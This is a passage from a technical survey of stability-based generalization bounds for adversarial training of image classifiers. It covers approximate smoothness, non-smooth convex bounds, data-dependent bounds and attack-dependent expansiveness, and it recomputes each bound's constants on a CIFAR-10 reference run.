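The adversarial loss is then smooth, and the theorems of Hardt and colleagues apply with β√(1 + κ²) in place of β. Farnia and Ozdaglar state the constant as β(1 + κ/2), but their proof gives β√(1 + κ²), and the stated constant fails for simple quadratic losses when κ exceeds 2.

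For convex losses, the old bound still holds unchanged if the step size is small enough. On the reference run with L = 1, it is again 0.032, provided β√(1 + κ²) is at most 200. For non-convex losses, with β = 1 and step sizes of 1/t, the bound rises from 0.016 without an attack to 0.034 at κ = 1 and 0.67 at κ = 10.

In the one-parameter example, the loss θ(x + δ) is linear in δ, so μ = 0 and the condition fails. The condition holds if we subtract a penalty (μ/2)δ² from the attacker's objective. When |θ| is below μρ, the attacker then chooses δ = θ/μ, and the adversarial loss becomes the parabola θx + θ²/(2μ). The gradient still changes by 2ρ in total, but now at a rate of 1/μ over an interval of width 2μρ, which shrinks to a point as μ goes to zero, so the kink returns in that limit.

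### Why networks do not meet the condition

The loss of a network has many local maxima within the permitted perturbations, whereas a strongly concave loss would have only one. For ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, strong concavity also fails locally. Within any region of inputs where no hidden unit switches on or off, the network's scores are linear in the input. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss in that region is convex in the input rather than concave. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and a small change in θ can move the maximum to a distant corner.

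In their 2022 stability analysis, Xiao and colleagues also rejected the assumption as unrealistic. They added that the resulting bound, of order αT/n, is the same as for ordinary training and so does not match the poor generalization of adversarial training.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also analysed an algorithm that takes one ascent step on the perturbing variable for each descent step on the parameters, instead of solving the maximization. Because the update does not involve a maximum, a smooth underlying loss is enough for a stability bound, even without concavity. With step sizes of at most c/t, the bound is of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n, as for ordinary non-convex training. They give no bound for the exact-maximization algorithm in this case.

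Their experiments with deep networks used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. On CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs, training and test values of the objective stayed close over 100,000 iterations when the networks alternated single steps. With 100 maximization steps for each minimization step, a considerable gap appeared after about 30,000 iterations. This suggests that solving the inner problem too thoroughly can hurt generalization, but the experiments didn't include adversarial training, which restarts its attack for every batch.

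### A bound without smoothness

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, kept the convexity assumption and dropped smoothness altogether. Let Δ_t be the distance between the two runs before step t. Expanding the squared distance after the step, as in the smooth proof, and using only convexity gives

$$\Delta_{t+1}^2 \le \Delta_t^2 + 4\alpha^2L^2 + 2\alpha\, a_t\,\Delta_t.$$

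The second term comes from α²‖g‖², because two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L. In the third term, a_t is the difference between the gradients of the two runs' losses at the same parameter vector. It is zero on a shared example and has length at most 2L on the differing one.

On shared examples only the second term remains. The squared distance then grows by at most 4α²L² per step, to at most 4α²L²T, so the distance itself is at most 2αL√T. A path made of T perpendicular steps grows in the same way. The differing example comes up T/n times on average and adds a second contribution:

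$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A(S)-A(S')\| \le 2\alpha L\sqrt{T} + \frac{4\alpha LT}{n}.$$

Multiplying by L gives a bound on the gap that does not contain the number of parameters. If T is smaller than n, the runs may never use the differing example, and the first term shrinks by a factor of order T/n. The reference run has T/n = 1.6, so this refinement does not help there.

The table compares the smooth and non-smooth convex bounds for the n and T of the reference run, with L = 1.

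| Step size α | Sum of step sizes | Smooth bound | Non-smooth bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 0.032 | 5.7 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 0.0032 | 0.57 |
| 0.00044 | 35 | 0.0014 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 0.00032 | 0.057 |

At the reference step size, the non-smooth bound is vacuous, and the √T term makes up 99% of it. Reducing the bound to 0.25, the generalization gap measured on a ResNet-18, would require a step size 23 times smaller. The step sizes would then sum to 35, less than 1% of the total in the schedule of Rice and colleagues.

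More data doesn't improve the bound if the step size and the number of passes stay fixed. With K passes over the data, T equals Kn and the first term is 2αL√(Kn), which increases with n. Bassily and colleagues therefore reduced the step size to order n^(−3/2) and increased the number of steps to n². The expected loss on new data then exceeds the smallest achievable loss by only order 1/√n, the best possible rate. They showed that their stability bound can't give this rate with fewer than order n² steps, whatever the step sizes. For 50,000 examples, n² is 2.5 billion steps, about 31,000 times as many as in the reference run.

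The theorem also does not apply to networks, which are not convex in θ. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* that if the ordinary loss is smooth but not convex, the adversarial loss is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes it convex. If (β/2)‖θ‖² is enough, a shared step can also multiply the squared distance by 1 + 2αβ. This factor alone allows the distance to grow about as much as in the smooth non-convex case.

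### The missing radius

In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) applied the non-smooth bound to adversarial training. They argued that the kinks in the adversarial loss make adversarial training less stable than ordinary training, and they proposed adding noise during training to avoid the kinks. The bound fits one feature of robust overfitting, since it grows with the number of steps and does not vanish when n is large.

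The radius ρ does not appear in the non-smooth bound. Xiao and colleagues compared two cases to show why this matters. When ρ is close to zero, adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training and generalizes about as well. At ρ = 16/255, it generalizes very poorly. The non-smooth bound has the same value in both cases. For a convex, smooth ordinary loss on the reference run with L = 1, the stability bound jumps from 0.032 at ρ = 0 to 5.7 at any positive radius.

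The radius ρ drops out of the bound when the proof replaces the difference between two gradients with its largest possible value, 2L. In the one-parameter example, that difference is at most 2ρ on a shared data point, so keeping it would give a term that goes to zero as ρ does. Xiao and colleagues built their analysis on this observation, using a condition they call approximate smoothness, which allows gradient jumps up to a fixed size.

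The bound has a related weakness. The ordinary loss has kinks too, because a small change in θ can switch a ReLU unit on or off, so a theorem that treats all kinks alike cannot explain why robust overfitting is so much worse than ordinary overfitting. Xiao and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is smooth, and defend this by citing results that the loss of very wide ReLU networks is nearly smooth. If so, the significant kinks come from the attack.

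### How many parameters the lower bound needs

Bassily and colleagues proved that their bound on the distance between the parameters is tight up to a constant factor. For parameters confined to a ball of radius 1, they constructed a convex loss and two neighbouring training sets for which the distance reaches order α√T, or order 1 if α√T exceeds 1. The construction needs min(T, 1/α²) parameters.

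Both runs start at zero. Most training examples have the loss max(0, θ₁ − ν, θ₂ − ν, …), where ν is a tiny positive number. Its gradient at zero is zero, so a run that uses only these examples never moves. The differing example's loss has a slight slope, so a step on it raises every coordinate to just above ν. The raised coordinates are then tied for the maximum, and each later step on an ordinary example lowers a different one by α. These moves are perpendicular, so after m of them the run is about α√m from zero.

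Each such move uses up one coordinate, so the construction needs many parameters. After 1/α² moves the distance is 1, the radius of the ball. On the reference run 1/α² is 10,000, and the network has about 4,600 times that many parameters. The dimension requirement therefore does not rule out this behaviour in a large network.

Xiao and colleagues cite this work as showing that SGD does not ensure uniform stability on convex non-smooth losses. But the lower bound is on the distance between parameters, and a large distance does not imply a large generalization gap. In this construction, the two final parameter vectors have almost the same loss on every example, because the common loss is zero at both and the slope of the differing example's loss can be arbitrarily small. Bassily and colleagues also point out that the construction fails if training starts from random parameters, as it does for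 neural networks, because the run would then miss the point where all the coordinates tie.

Adversarial losses are also a special kind of non-smooth function. Extending the one-parameter example to d coordinates, with ordinary loss ⟨θ, x⟩ and an ℓ∞ attack, gives the adversarial loss ⟨θ, x⟩ + ρ‖θ‖₁, which is a sum of one-parameter losses. Shared steps cannot widen the gap between the two runs beyond 2αρ in any coordinate, so the expected distance is at most 2αρ√d + 2αLT/n. The kinks contribute 0.035 on the reference data, whereas the general bound allows 5.7L. Their contribution does not grow with T and disappears as ρ goes to zero, but it depends on the input dimension d. This calculation works only because the coordinates do not interact, whereas in any real network they do.

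### Overfitting by gradient descent in high dimension

Researchers later asked whether non-smooth losses can cause a large generalization gap, not just a large distance between parameters. The main results concern gradient descent on the full training set, with convex Lipschitz losses that were designed to test this and need not be smooth.

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) showed in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD* that gradient descent can overfit badly after as many steps as SGD needs to reach a low expected loss on new data. To get within a small distance e of the lowest achievable loss, SGD needs order 1/e² steps, but gradient descent can need order 1/e⁴. With e = 1/√n, this is order n² steps for gradient descent, the same number that Bassily and colleagues needed. Gradient descent on such losses therefore does require the long training time, which is not a product of loose stability analysis.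 However, the construction used to show this needs a number of parameters exponential in n.

*The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduced this to order n² parameters. Ignoring constants, that is 2.5 billion for the reference dataset, about 54 times as many as the reference network has. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) reduced it further by showing that, with standard step sizes and training lengths, the gap can be of order p/n + 1/√n, up to logarithms and until it reaches a constant. About n parameters are then enough for severe overfitting, and the reference network has 920 times that many. In this worst case, gradient descent generalizes no better than an arbitrary minimizer of the training loss.

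These results are consistent with the parameter-free upper bound. A bound that doesn't depend on p has to cover problems of every dimension, including those where p exceeds n and gradient descent overfits, so it must be large for the usual step sizes and training lengths. But with small enough steps, the bound of Bassily and colleagues guarantees a small gap at any p.

Training can succeed even when its stability bound is vacuous. For example, a single pass of SGD with step size of order 1/√n has a vacuous stability bound on non-smooth convex losses. Bassily and colleagues note that its expected loss on new data is still guaranteed to be within order 1/√n of the best achievable, by a classical argument that does not use stability. That argument requires a fresh example at every step, but adversarial training usually passes over the same images hundreds of times.

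## A stability bound that grows with the perturbation radius

In their 2022 stability analysis, Xiao and colleagues replaced the gradient difference of 2L in the non-smooth proof with a term proportional to the perturbation radius ρ. Their bound equals the one for ordinary training at ρ = 0 and grows as ρ increases.

### Approximate smoothness

A loss h is η-approximately β-smooth if any two parameter vectors u and v satisfy

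$$\|\nabla h(u)-\nabla h(v)\| \le \beta\|u-v\| + \eta.$$

When η = 0, this is ordinary smoothness. A positive η also allows the gradient to jump by up to η between arbitrarily close vectors, as it does at a kink.

To show that the adversarial loss has this property, Xiao and colleagues assume that the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit change in θ and by at most L_z per unit change in the input. They measure the input change in the attack's norm.

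1. Let δ_u and δ_v be the worst perturbations at u and v. The gradients of the adversarial loss are then the ordinary gradients at x + δ_u and x + δ_v.
2. Moving from u to v, with the input held at x + δ_u, changes the gradient by at most β‖u − v‖.
3. Moving the input from x + δ_u to x + δ_v, with the parameters held at v, changes it by at most L_z‖δ_u − δ_v‖. Both perturbations have size at most ρ, so this is at most 2L_zρ.

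The adversarial loss is therefore approximately smooth with η = 2L_zρ. In the one-parameter example, the loss θx has gradient x, so L_z = 1 and η = 2ρ, which equals the size of the jump. This argument allows the worst perturbation to move anywhere within the permitted box, so unlike the analysis of Farnia and Ozdaglar, it does not require the loss to be concave in the perturbation.

The bound can depend on the input dimension d through L_z. For the linear loss ⟨θ, x⟩, an ℓ∞ attack can change the gradient by up to ρ√d, so L_z is √d, or about 55 on CIFAR-10.

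### The convex bound

Suppose the ordinary loss is convex in θ, and consider a step on an example that both training sets share. If both runs used the input x + δ_u, this would be an ordinary SGD step on a smooth convex loss, which does not move the runs apart. The run at v actually uses x + δ_v. That changes its gradient by at most η, and therefore its next position by at most αη. So a shared step increases the distance by at most αη, and a step on the differing example, which has probability 1/n, increases it by at most 2αL. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives

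$$\text{gap} \le L\Big(\eta + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

Xiao and colleagues prove this for every convex, approximately smooth loss with Lipschitz constant L, provided no step size exceeds 1/β.

On the reference run with L = L_z = 1, η is 0.063 and the step sizes add up to 800. The adversarial term Lη∑α_t is therefore about 50, while the standard term is still 0.032. The bound exceeds 1 after about 1,600 steps, or four epochs in batches of 128. The two terms would be equal at a radius of 1/50,000, or 0.005 of a brightness level, so the adversarial term determines the bound at any practical radius.

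The adversarial term does not contain n, so it stays at 50 with ten times as much data if the number of steps is fixed. With a fixed number of passes over the data, T grows with n and the term grows too. The bound is slightly loose here because the proof adds αη even for steps before the runs first use the differing example, when they are still identical. Leaving those steps out would halve the value for the reference run but change little for training in batches, which uses every image within the first 391 updates.

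The derivation above does not require the attack to find the exact worst perturbation. It uses only the fact that both perturbations lie in the permitted box, so the same bound holds for PGD, random noise or any other perturbation of size at most ρ, and it cannot be used to rank attacks. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless add a correction to ρ because real attacks do not find the exact worst perturbation. The correction is the largest distance between the perturbation found and the worst one, and they interpret the result as showing that weak attacks lead to worse generalization.

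### A lower bound and a sharper upper bound

Xiao and colleagues also proved that, for some convex and approximately smooth losses, the expected distance between the two parameter vectors is at least of order

$$\eta\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{L\alpha T}{n}.$$

The construction is the one by Bassily and colleagues, with slopes of size η instead of L, and it needs at least T parameters. Xiao and colleagues say that the resulting lower bound matches their upper bound in its dependence on η. The two bounds still differ by a factor of √T, which is 283 on the reference run.

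An inequality from their own proof closes this difference when the attack is exact. If g is the difference between the two runs' gradients on a shared example, then

$$\langle g, u-v\rangle \ge \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\max\{0, \|g\|-\eta\}\big)^2.$$

For α ≤ 1/β, the squared distance after the step is therefore at most

$$\|u-v\|^2 - 2\alpha^2\big(\max\{0,\|g\|-\eta\}\big)^2 + \alpha^2\|g\|^2 \le \|u-v\|^2 + 2\alpha^2\eta^2.$$

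The left-hand side is largest when ‖g‖ = 2η. Each shared step thus adds at most 2α²η² to the squared distance, so T of them contribute at most √2·αη√T to the distance itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A(S)-A(S')\| \le \sqrt{2}\,\eta\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{2L\alpha T}{n}.$$

This has the same order as the lower bound. Xiao and colleagues used the inequality to bound how much the distance grows at each step, rather than how much its square grows, which gives T instead of √T.

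The table compares the resulting bounds on the gap for the reference run, with L = L_z = 1.

| Radius ρ | Non-smooth bound | Bound of Xiao and colleagues | Sharper bound, exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 2/255 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 0.095 |
| 4/255 | 5.7 | 25.1 | 0.16 |
| 8/255 | 5.7 | 50.2 | 0.28 |
| 10/255 | 5.7 | 62.8 | 0.35 |

At radius 8/255, the bound of Xiao and colleagues is smaller than the non-smooth bound only for about the first 1,000 steps. The sharper bound is never vacuous in this table, but this depends on the constants being set to 1. Its adversarial term is proportional to L·L_z and passes 1 when that product reaches 4. The sharper bound is close to the gap of 0.25 measured on a ResNet-18 only by coincidence.

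The sharper bound also requires an attack that finds the true maximum, since otherwise the update is not a gradient of the convex adversarial loss. Suppose the attack in the one-parameter example wrongly chose −ρ for positive θ and ρ for negative θ. Each shared step at x = 0 would then move two runs on opposite sides of zero another 2αρ apart, so the distance between them would grow in proportion to T. The linear rate therefore cannot be improved for arbitrary attacks.

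### Non-convex and strongly convex losses

For non-convex losses between 0 and 1, Xiao and colleagues assume step sizes of at most 1/(βt) and prove

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\beta + (2L^2 + L\eta n)\,T}{\beta(n-1)}.$$

With all constants equal to 1, this is about 5,000 on the reference data, even though these step sizes add up to only 12. The value is so large because the proof assumes that the runs start to separate at the first step, instead of choosing the best t₀ as Hardt and colleagues did. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, apply the same choice to the adversarial loss. For step sizes of at most c/t, with b = βc, they give

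$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1+1/b}{n}\,\big(2cL^2 + nc\eta L\big)^{1/(b+1)}\,T^{\,b/(b+1)}.$$

This lowers the value from 5,000 to 0.63, compared with 0.016 for ordinary training under the same schedule. Training in batches of 128 raises it to 7.2.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that convexity makes no major difference to the analysis. This is fair for bounds that grow linearly in T, but the √T bound above depends on convexity. They also found that SGD on a non-convex, approximately smooth loss may not reach a point where the gradient is zero. Their convergence bound on the gradient includes a term that depends on η and does not shrink with longer training.

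If the loss is μ-strongly convex, the gap is at most Lη/μ + 2L²/(μn), which does not grow with the number of training steps but still includes a penalty proportional to ρ. Weight decay can make the loss strongly convex when the rest of the loss is convex. Xiao and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 in their experiments, which would give a bound of 125 on the reference data, worse than the 50 from the ordinary convex theorem.

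### When to stop, and what averaging gains

To find the best stopping time for a constant step size, Xiao and colleagues add a classical bound on how far SGD is from the lowest training loss. With D the distance from the starting point to a minimizer, the expected adversarial loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by at most

$$L\eta\alpha T + \frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n} + \frac{D^2}{\alpha T} + L^2\alpha.$$

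Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best stopping time and the bound at that time:

$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta + 2L^2/n}}, \qquad 2D\sqrt{L\eta+\frac{2L^2}{n}} + L^2\alpha.$$

With D = L = L_z = 1, training on the reference data should stop after about 400 steps, where the bound is 0.51. Without an attack, it should stop after about 16,000 steps, where the bound is 0.023. For exact attacks at radius 8/255, the √T bound moves the stopping time to about 3,600 steps and lowers the bound to 0.09. In each case, the stopping time T* depends on D, which is unknown before training, so Xiao and colleagues recommend using a validation set to choose when to stop.

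*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming convexity. It finds that early stopping can control the generalization bound for sufficiently wide shallow networks with smooth activation functions, whatever the initialization.

Xiao and colleagues treat cyclic learning rates as another form of early stopping. If the step size rises linearly from zero to 2α and then falls back to zero over T steps, the step sizes add up to αT, the same as with a constant α. The bound is therefore unchanged for a given T, and the cyclic schedule helps by reducing the number of steps needed.

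As in ordinary training, averaging the parameters over the whole run halves the stability bound for convex losses when the step size is constant. The bound on the distance between the two runs grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its average over the run is half its final value. The distance between the two averaged parameter vectors is at most the average distance between the runs. The bound on the training loss stays the same.

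Xiao and colleagues state that averaging halves the bound for any step sizes up to 1/β, but their proof shows this only when large and small steps are balanced between the two halves of training. Earlier gradients affect more of the averaged vectors, so averaging helps less when the large steps come first. With the schedule of Rice and colleagues, which starts with large steps, averaging lowers the bound by only 27%. With the √T bound and a constant step size, averaging lowers the adversarial term by a third.

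### Experiments with different radii

Xiao and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using PGD attacks at radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255, 8/255 and 10/255. For each dataset and radius, they used three learning-rate schedules: a constant rate of 0.01, the stepped schedule of Rice and colleagues, and a cyclic schedule that rises for 80 epochs and falls for 120. On ImageNet, they started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and continued training for 50 epochs. They observed robust overfitting on all four datasets.

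In the runs with a constant learning rate, which are closest to the theory, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as the bound suggests. Xiao and colleagues describe the decline as nearly proportional to T at a radius of 2/255 and closer to √T at large radii. They match these rates to their upper bound, of order ρT, and their lower bound, of order ρ√T. They report no error bars or fitted exponents.

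The match is doubtful for theoretical reasons too. For a convex loss and an exact attack, the adversarial term can grow no faster than √T, so a decline proportional to T must have another cause. The loss is not convex, PGD is not exact, and L and L_z may grow as the weights grow. The bounds also concern the difference between training and test loss, not the rate at which test accuracy falls.

Wang and colleagues measured the generalization gap by training a ResNet-18 at radii from 0 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. The gap increased with the radius and was already large at 2/255.

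### Does this explain robust overfitting?

According to Xiao and colleagues, test performance eventually deteriorates in adversarial training because the term LηαT, which is not divided by n, comes to outweigh the gains from further optimization. In ordinary training, the standard term stays small because it is divided by n.

This account is consistent with overfitting that worsens with the radius and training time, but the theorems do not prove that this happens. The generalization gap need not grow with T just because its upper bound does. The lower bound shows that instability can occur, but only in the distance between parameters and only for a piecewise linear loss constructed for this purpose. As with the construction of Bassily and colleagues, a large distance between parameters does not imply a large generalization gap.

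The explanation has more trouble with the timing of robust overfitting. In the schedule of Rice and colleagues, the first 100 epochs account for 95% of the summed step sizes, so the convex bound rises by only about 5% over the last 100. Yet robust overfitting set in during those last 100 epochs, and the gap grew by more than eight points. Wang and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, robust test accuracy rose until the first cut in the learning rate and fell afterwards, although the gap grew throughout training. Neither the stability bound nor the optimization bound predicts a turning point at that cut. Overfitting can also occur without a cut, as the constant-rate experiments show, so the explanation may hold there but miss what triggers overfitting in the usual schedule.

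The explanation also relies on L_z, which Xiao and colleagues did not measure. In a ReLU network, a small change in the input can switch a unit on or off and make the gradient jump, so strictly speaking L_z is infinite. To reduce L_z, they suggest using smoother activation functions or penalizing a local version of it. Tian and Mao instead attribute robust overfitting under PGD to the sign function in the attack.

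In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless repeat the explanation and derive a version of the non-convex theorem for cross-entropy, with constants that describe the network's scores instead of its loss. The permitted gradient jump in this version has one part proportional to the radius ρ and another that remains when ρ is zero. With all the constants equal to 1, the bound is vacuous from the first step, and raising ρ from 0 to 8/255 increases it by only 6%. The bound therefore loses most of the dependence on ρ that approximate smoothness was meant to introduce.

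### Bounds that depend on the data

Wang and colleagues replaced uniform stability, which measures the worst-case effect of swapping one training example, with on-average stability, which measures the expected effect when all the examples come from the real distribution. This weaker condition is enough to bound the generalization gap.

For convex losses and a single pass over the data, they bound the gap by

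$$\Big(L\eta + \frac{2L\sigma}{n}\Big)\sum_t\alpha_t + \frac{4L}{n}\sqrt{\sum_t\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{r + \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\sum_t\alpha_t^2 + \eta L\sum_t\alpha_t}.$$

Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient across examples, and r is the excess adversarial loss at the starting point. A good starting point or very similar examples therefore lower the stability bound.

But the adversarial term Lη∑α_t is the same as before, and it is 31 for one pass over the reference data (50,000 steps). With L = β = σ = r = 1, the remaining terms add up to 0.031, while the standard term of Xiao and colleagues is 0.020 over the same steps. The remaining terms are smaller than that standard term only if σ is below about half of L. With the constants included, the bounds of Wang and colleagues can therefore be worse than the uniform ones, although Wang and colleagues say they are no worse.

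In the non-convex case, Wang and colleagues replace β with a quantity γ ≤ β that depends partly on the average curvature of the loss at the starting point. The theorem requires very small steps. For 50,000 steps and β = 1, the step sizes must be at most about 0.001/t, which add up to 0.012, so with L = 1 training can move the parameters by no more than 0.012 in total. They also state that the bound falls as n grows, but this holds only for η = 0, because at any fixed positive radius the powers of n cancel when T = n.

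A version of the bound for several passes keeps β but multiplies T by the expected adversarial loss on new data. This loss is unknown, but solving the inequality gives an upper limit on it. In the earlier example with a value of 0.63, a network with zero adversarial training loss would have an expected adversarial loss of at most 0.40.

Wang and colleagues developed these bounds to study data poisoning, in which someone subtly alters training images to make networks trained on them perform badly. Some poisoning methods, called stability attacks, are designed to remain effective under adversarial training. They add easily learned patterns that are absent from clean images. The bound of Xiao and colleagues is the same for clean and poisoned data because its constants must hold for every possible image. On-average bounds can change when the data is poisoned, because σ, r and the curvature depend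 on the data distribution.

To test this, Wang and colleagues poisoned both the training and test images of CIFAR-10 by up to 8/255 and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at radius 4/255. The stability attacks that were effective narrowed the robust generalization gap. On CIFAR-100, a larger poisoning budget lowered robust test accuracy and narrowed the gap further. This confirms that the gap depends on the data, which a bound with worst-case constants cannot reflect. The results are weaker evidence for the new bounds because Wang and colleagues compared only the direction of the changes and did not calculate the bounds for these runs.

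### Training spread over several machines

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the convex bound to decentralized training. In their setting, K agents each hold N examples. At every step, each agent updates its own parameters on a perturbed example and then takes a weighted average of its parameters and those of its neighbours in a network. For every agent, the gap is at most

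$$2L\Big(L_z\rho + \frac{L}{KN}\Big)\sum_t\alpha_t.$$

This is the earlier bound with n = KN. It has the same form because averaging with neighbours does not increase the average distance between two runs. Adding agents reduces the standard term, as adding data does, but leaves the adversarial term unchanged.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the result on logistic regression, where the loss is convex and a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. Ten agents each had 10 artificial examples with 200 features and a 10% chance of a flipped label. The gap, averaged over 15 trials, grew with both the radius and the number of steps. It was also smaller when all the agents communicated with each other than when they worked alone. The bound does not capture this effect, because it has the same value for every pattern of connections. It measures each agent's gap against the training data of all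 ten agents, and an agent working alone trains on only a tenth of that data.

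## Stability bounds that depend on the attack used in training

Xiao and colleagues' bound has the same value for PGD, random noise or any other perturbation of size at most ρ. Tian and Mao derived bounds that differ between attacks because they depend on how far an attack's perturbed input moves when the network's parameters change slightly.

### One perturbation for training, another for evaluation

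Tian and Mao use two perturbation rules. The rule π produces the inputs for training, and the rule J produces the inputs for measuring the loss. Each rule takes an example and the current parameters and returns an input within the permitted box. The measured loss is

$$h_J(\theta; x, y) = \ell(\theta; J(x; y, \theta), y).$$

This is the adversarial loss if J finds the exact worst perturbation, and the ordinary loss if J leaves the input unchanged. Training is ordinary SGD if π leaves the input unchanged.

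In practice, the same imperfect attack is often used for both training and testing. Tian and Mao trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only three PGD steps of 7/255 each, which is far from exact maximization. The network's test error under the same attack still began to rise after the first learning-rate cut.

The theory makes assumptions only about the ordinary loss. The loss changes by at most L per unit change in the parameters θ and at most L_x per unit change in the input. Its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit change in θ and at most Γ per unit change in the input. All distances are Euclidean.

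### Expansiveness and its cut-off

The expansiveness of a rule J with cut-off c is

$$q_c(J) = \sup_{(x,y)}\ \sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c} \frac{\|J(x;y,\theta)-J(x;y,\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}.$$

With c = 0, this is the Lipschitz constant of the rule as a function of the parameters. Attacks that use the sign function generally have no finite Lipschitz constant. In the one-parameter example, the worst perturbation jumps by 2ρ as θ passes through zero, so the ratio grows without limit as two values of θ approach zero from opposite sides.

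A positive cut-off c excludes pairs of parameter vectors closer than c. Two permitted inputs are at most 2ρ√d apart, so q_c is at most 2ρ√d/c for every attack. On the reference run, 2ρ√d is about 3.5. Tian and Mao justify the cut-off by saying that extremely small parameter changes do not arise in practice.

For PGD they also give a limit that does not involve c. Let G be the function that PGD applies to the input gradient before each step, normally the sign function, and let g be its Lipschitz constant. Suppose the input gradient changes by at most Γ per unit change in the parameters and β_x per unit change in the input. Per unit of parameter change, one attack step of size κ adds at most κgΓ to the distance between the two perturbed inputs. It also stretches the distance already there by at most 1 + κgβ_x, and clipping cannot increase it. After K steps,

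$$q_c \le \min\Big\{\kappa g\Gamma\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(1+\kappa g\beta_x)^i,\ \frac{2\rho\sqrt d}{c}\Big\}.$$

The sign function has no finite g, so for the usual attack only the second limit applies.

### From parameter distance to the gap

Suppose two runs on training sets that differ in one example end at θ and θ′, a distance Δ_T apart. The first lemma bounds the resulting change in the measured loss:

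1. The change in parameters alters the loss by at most LΔ_T. The change in the perturbed input alters it by at most L_x times the distance that the input moves.
2. If the runs end at least c\* apart, the input moves by at most q_{c\*}(J)Δ_T.
3. If they end closer than c\*, the only available limit on the input's movement is 2ρ√d.

Let Q(c\*) be the probability of the last case. Averaging over the algorithm's random choices gives

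$$\text{gap} \le s \le \big(L + q_{c^*}(J)\,L_x\big)\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T + 2\rho\sqrt d\,L_x\,Q(c^*).$$

The lemma is weaker than necessary for an exact attack. The true adversarial loss has the same Lipschitz constant L as the ordinary loss, so s is at most L·EΔ_T even if the worst perturbation changes abruptly with θ. The extra terms are needed for an imperfect attack such as PGD, because a small change in θ can lead it to a different local maximum with a very different loss.

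### How far training separates two runs

The main theorem bounds EΔ_T by following both runs step by step. It keeps the two effects from the non-convex proof for ordinary SGD, growth by a factor of at most 1 + αβ on shared examples and an average push of at most 2αL/n from the differing one. The attack adds a third effect. The two runs perturb a shared example differently, which moves them apart by at most another αΓq_c(π)Δ_t. Together,

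$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_{t+1} \le \big(1+\alpha\beta+\alpha\Gamma q_c(\pi)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_t + \frac{2\alpha L}{n}.$$

Tian and Mao require step sizes of at most 1/β, replace α by 1/β and add up the steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T \le \frac{2L}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{q_c(\pi)\,\Gamma}{\beta}\Big)^{t}.$$

The factor before the sum is the average effect of the differing example in one step. Each power in the sum shows how much that effect can grow over t later steps, and the attack increases this growth through q_c(π). Substituting this expression into the lemma gives a bound on the gap that does not contain the number of parameters p.

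The analyst can choose c\* in the lemma, but c in this theorem is the smallest nonzero distance between the two runs at any step, over all of the algorithm's random choices. Tian and Mao concede that taking this minimum may be overly pessimistic. The first step on the differing example leaves the runs at most 2αL apart, so on the reference run with L = 1, c is at most 0.02 and the ceiling 2ρ√d/c is at least 174. The theorem sets no lower limit on c, which could also shrink as n grows.

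### When the bound falls as 1/n

If the number of steps is fixed and q_c(π) stays bounded as n grows, EΔ_T falls as 1/n. If J also has a finite Lipschitz constant, setting c\* = 0 makes Q zero, and the whole bound falls as 1/n.

For other rules, Tian and Mao give a second argument, which assumes that the mean squared distance between the runs shrinks faster than 1/n². They set c\* to the mean distance minus a chosen margin. Under that assumption, the margin eventually exceeds the mean distance, so c\* becomes negative and the argument fails.

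When evaluation uses sign-PGD, they obtain a bound that tends to a constant. If the runs never end more than B apart, then for large n the gap is at most about

$$\Big(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T}{B}\Big)\,2\rho\sqrt d\,L_x.$$

On the reference run this approaches 3.5L_x. The constant therefore depends on the input dimension d, though not on p, and doubling an image's height and width doubles it. The constant is also vacuous if a permitted perturbation can raise a capped loss from 0 to 1 on even one example. Such a perturbation has length at most ρ√d, so L_x is at least 1/(ρ√d) and the constant is at least 2.

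Tian and Mao see a tension in this formula, since more stable training lowers EΔ_T and so raises the factor in front. They add that the true gap may still vanish. The tension comes from Q, which counts identical runs as if their perturbed inputs could lie at opposite corners of the box. Identical runs produce identical perturbed inputs, and two runs differ only if training has used the differing example, which has probability at most T/n. Hence

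$$\text{gap} \le L\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T + 2\rho\sqrt d\,L_x\,\frac{T}{n}.$$

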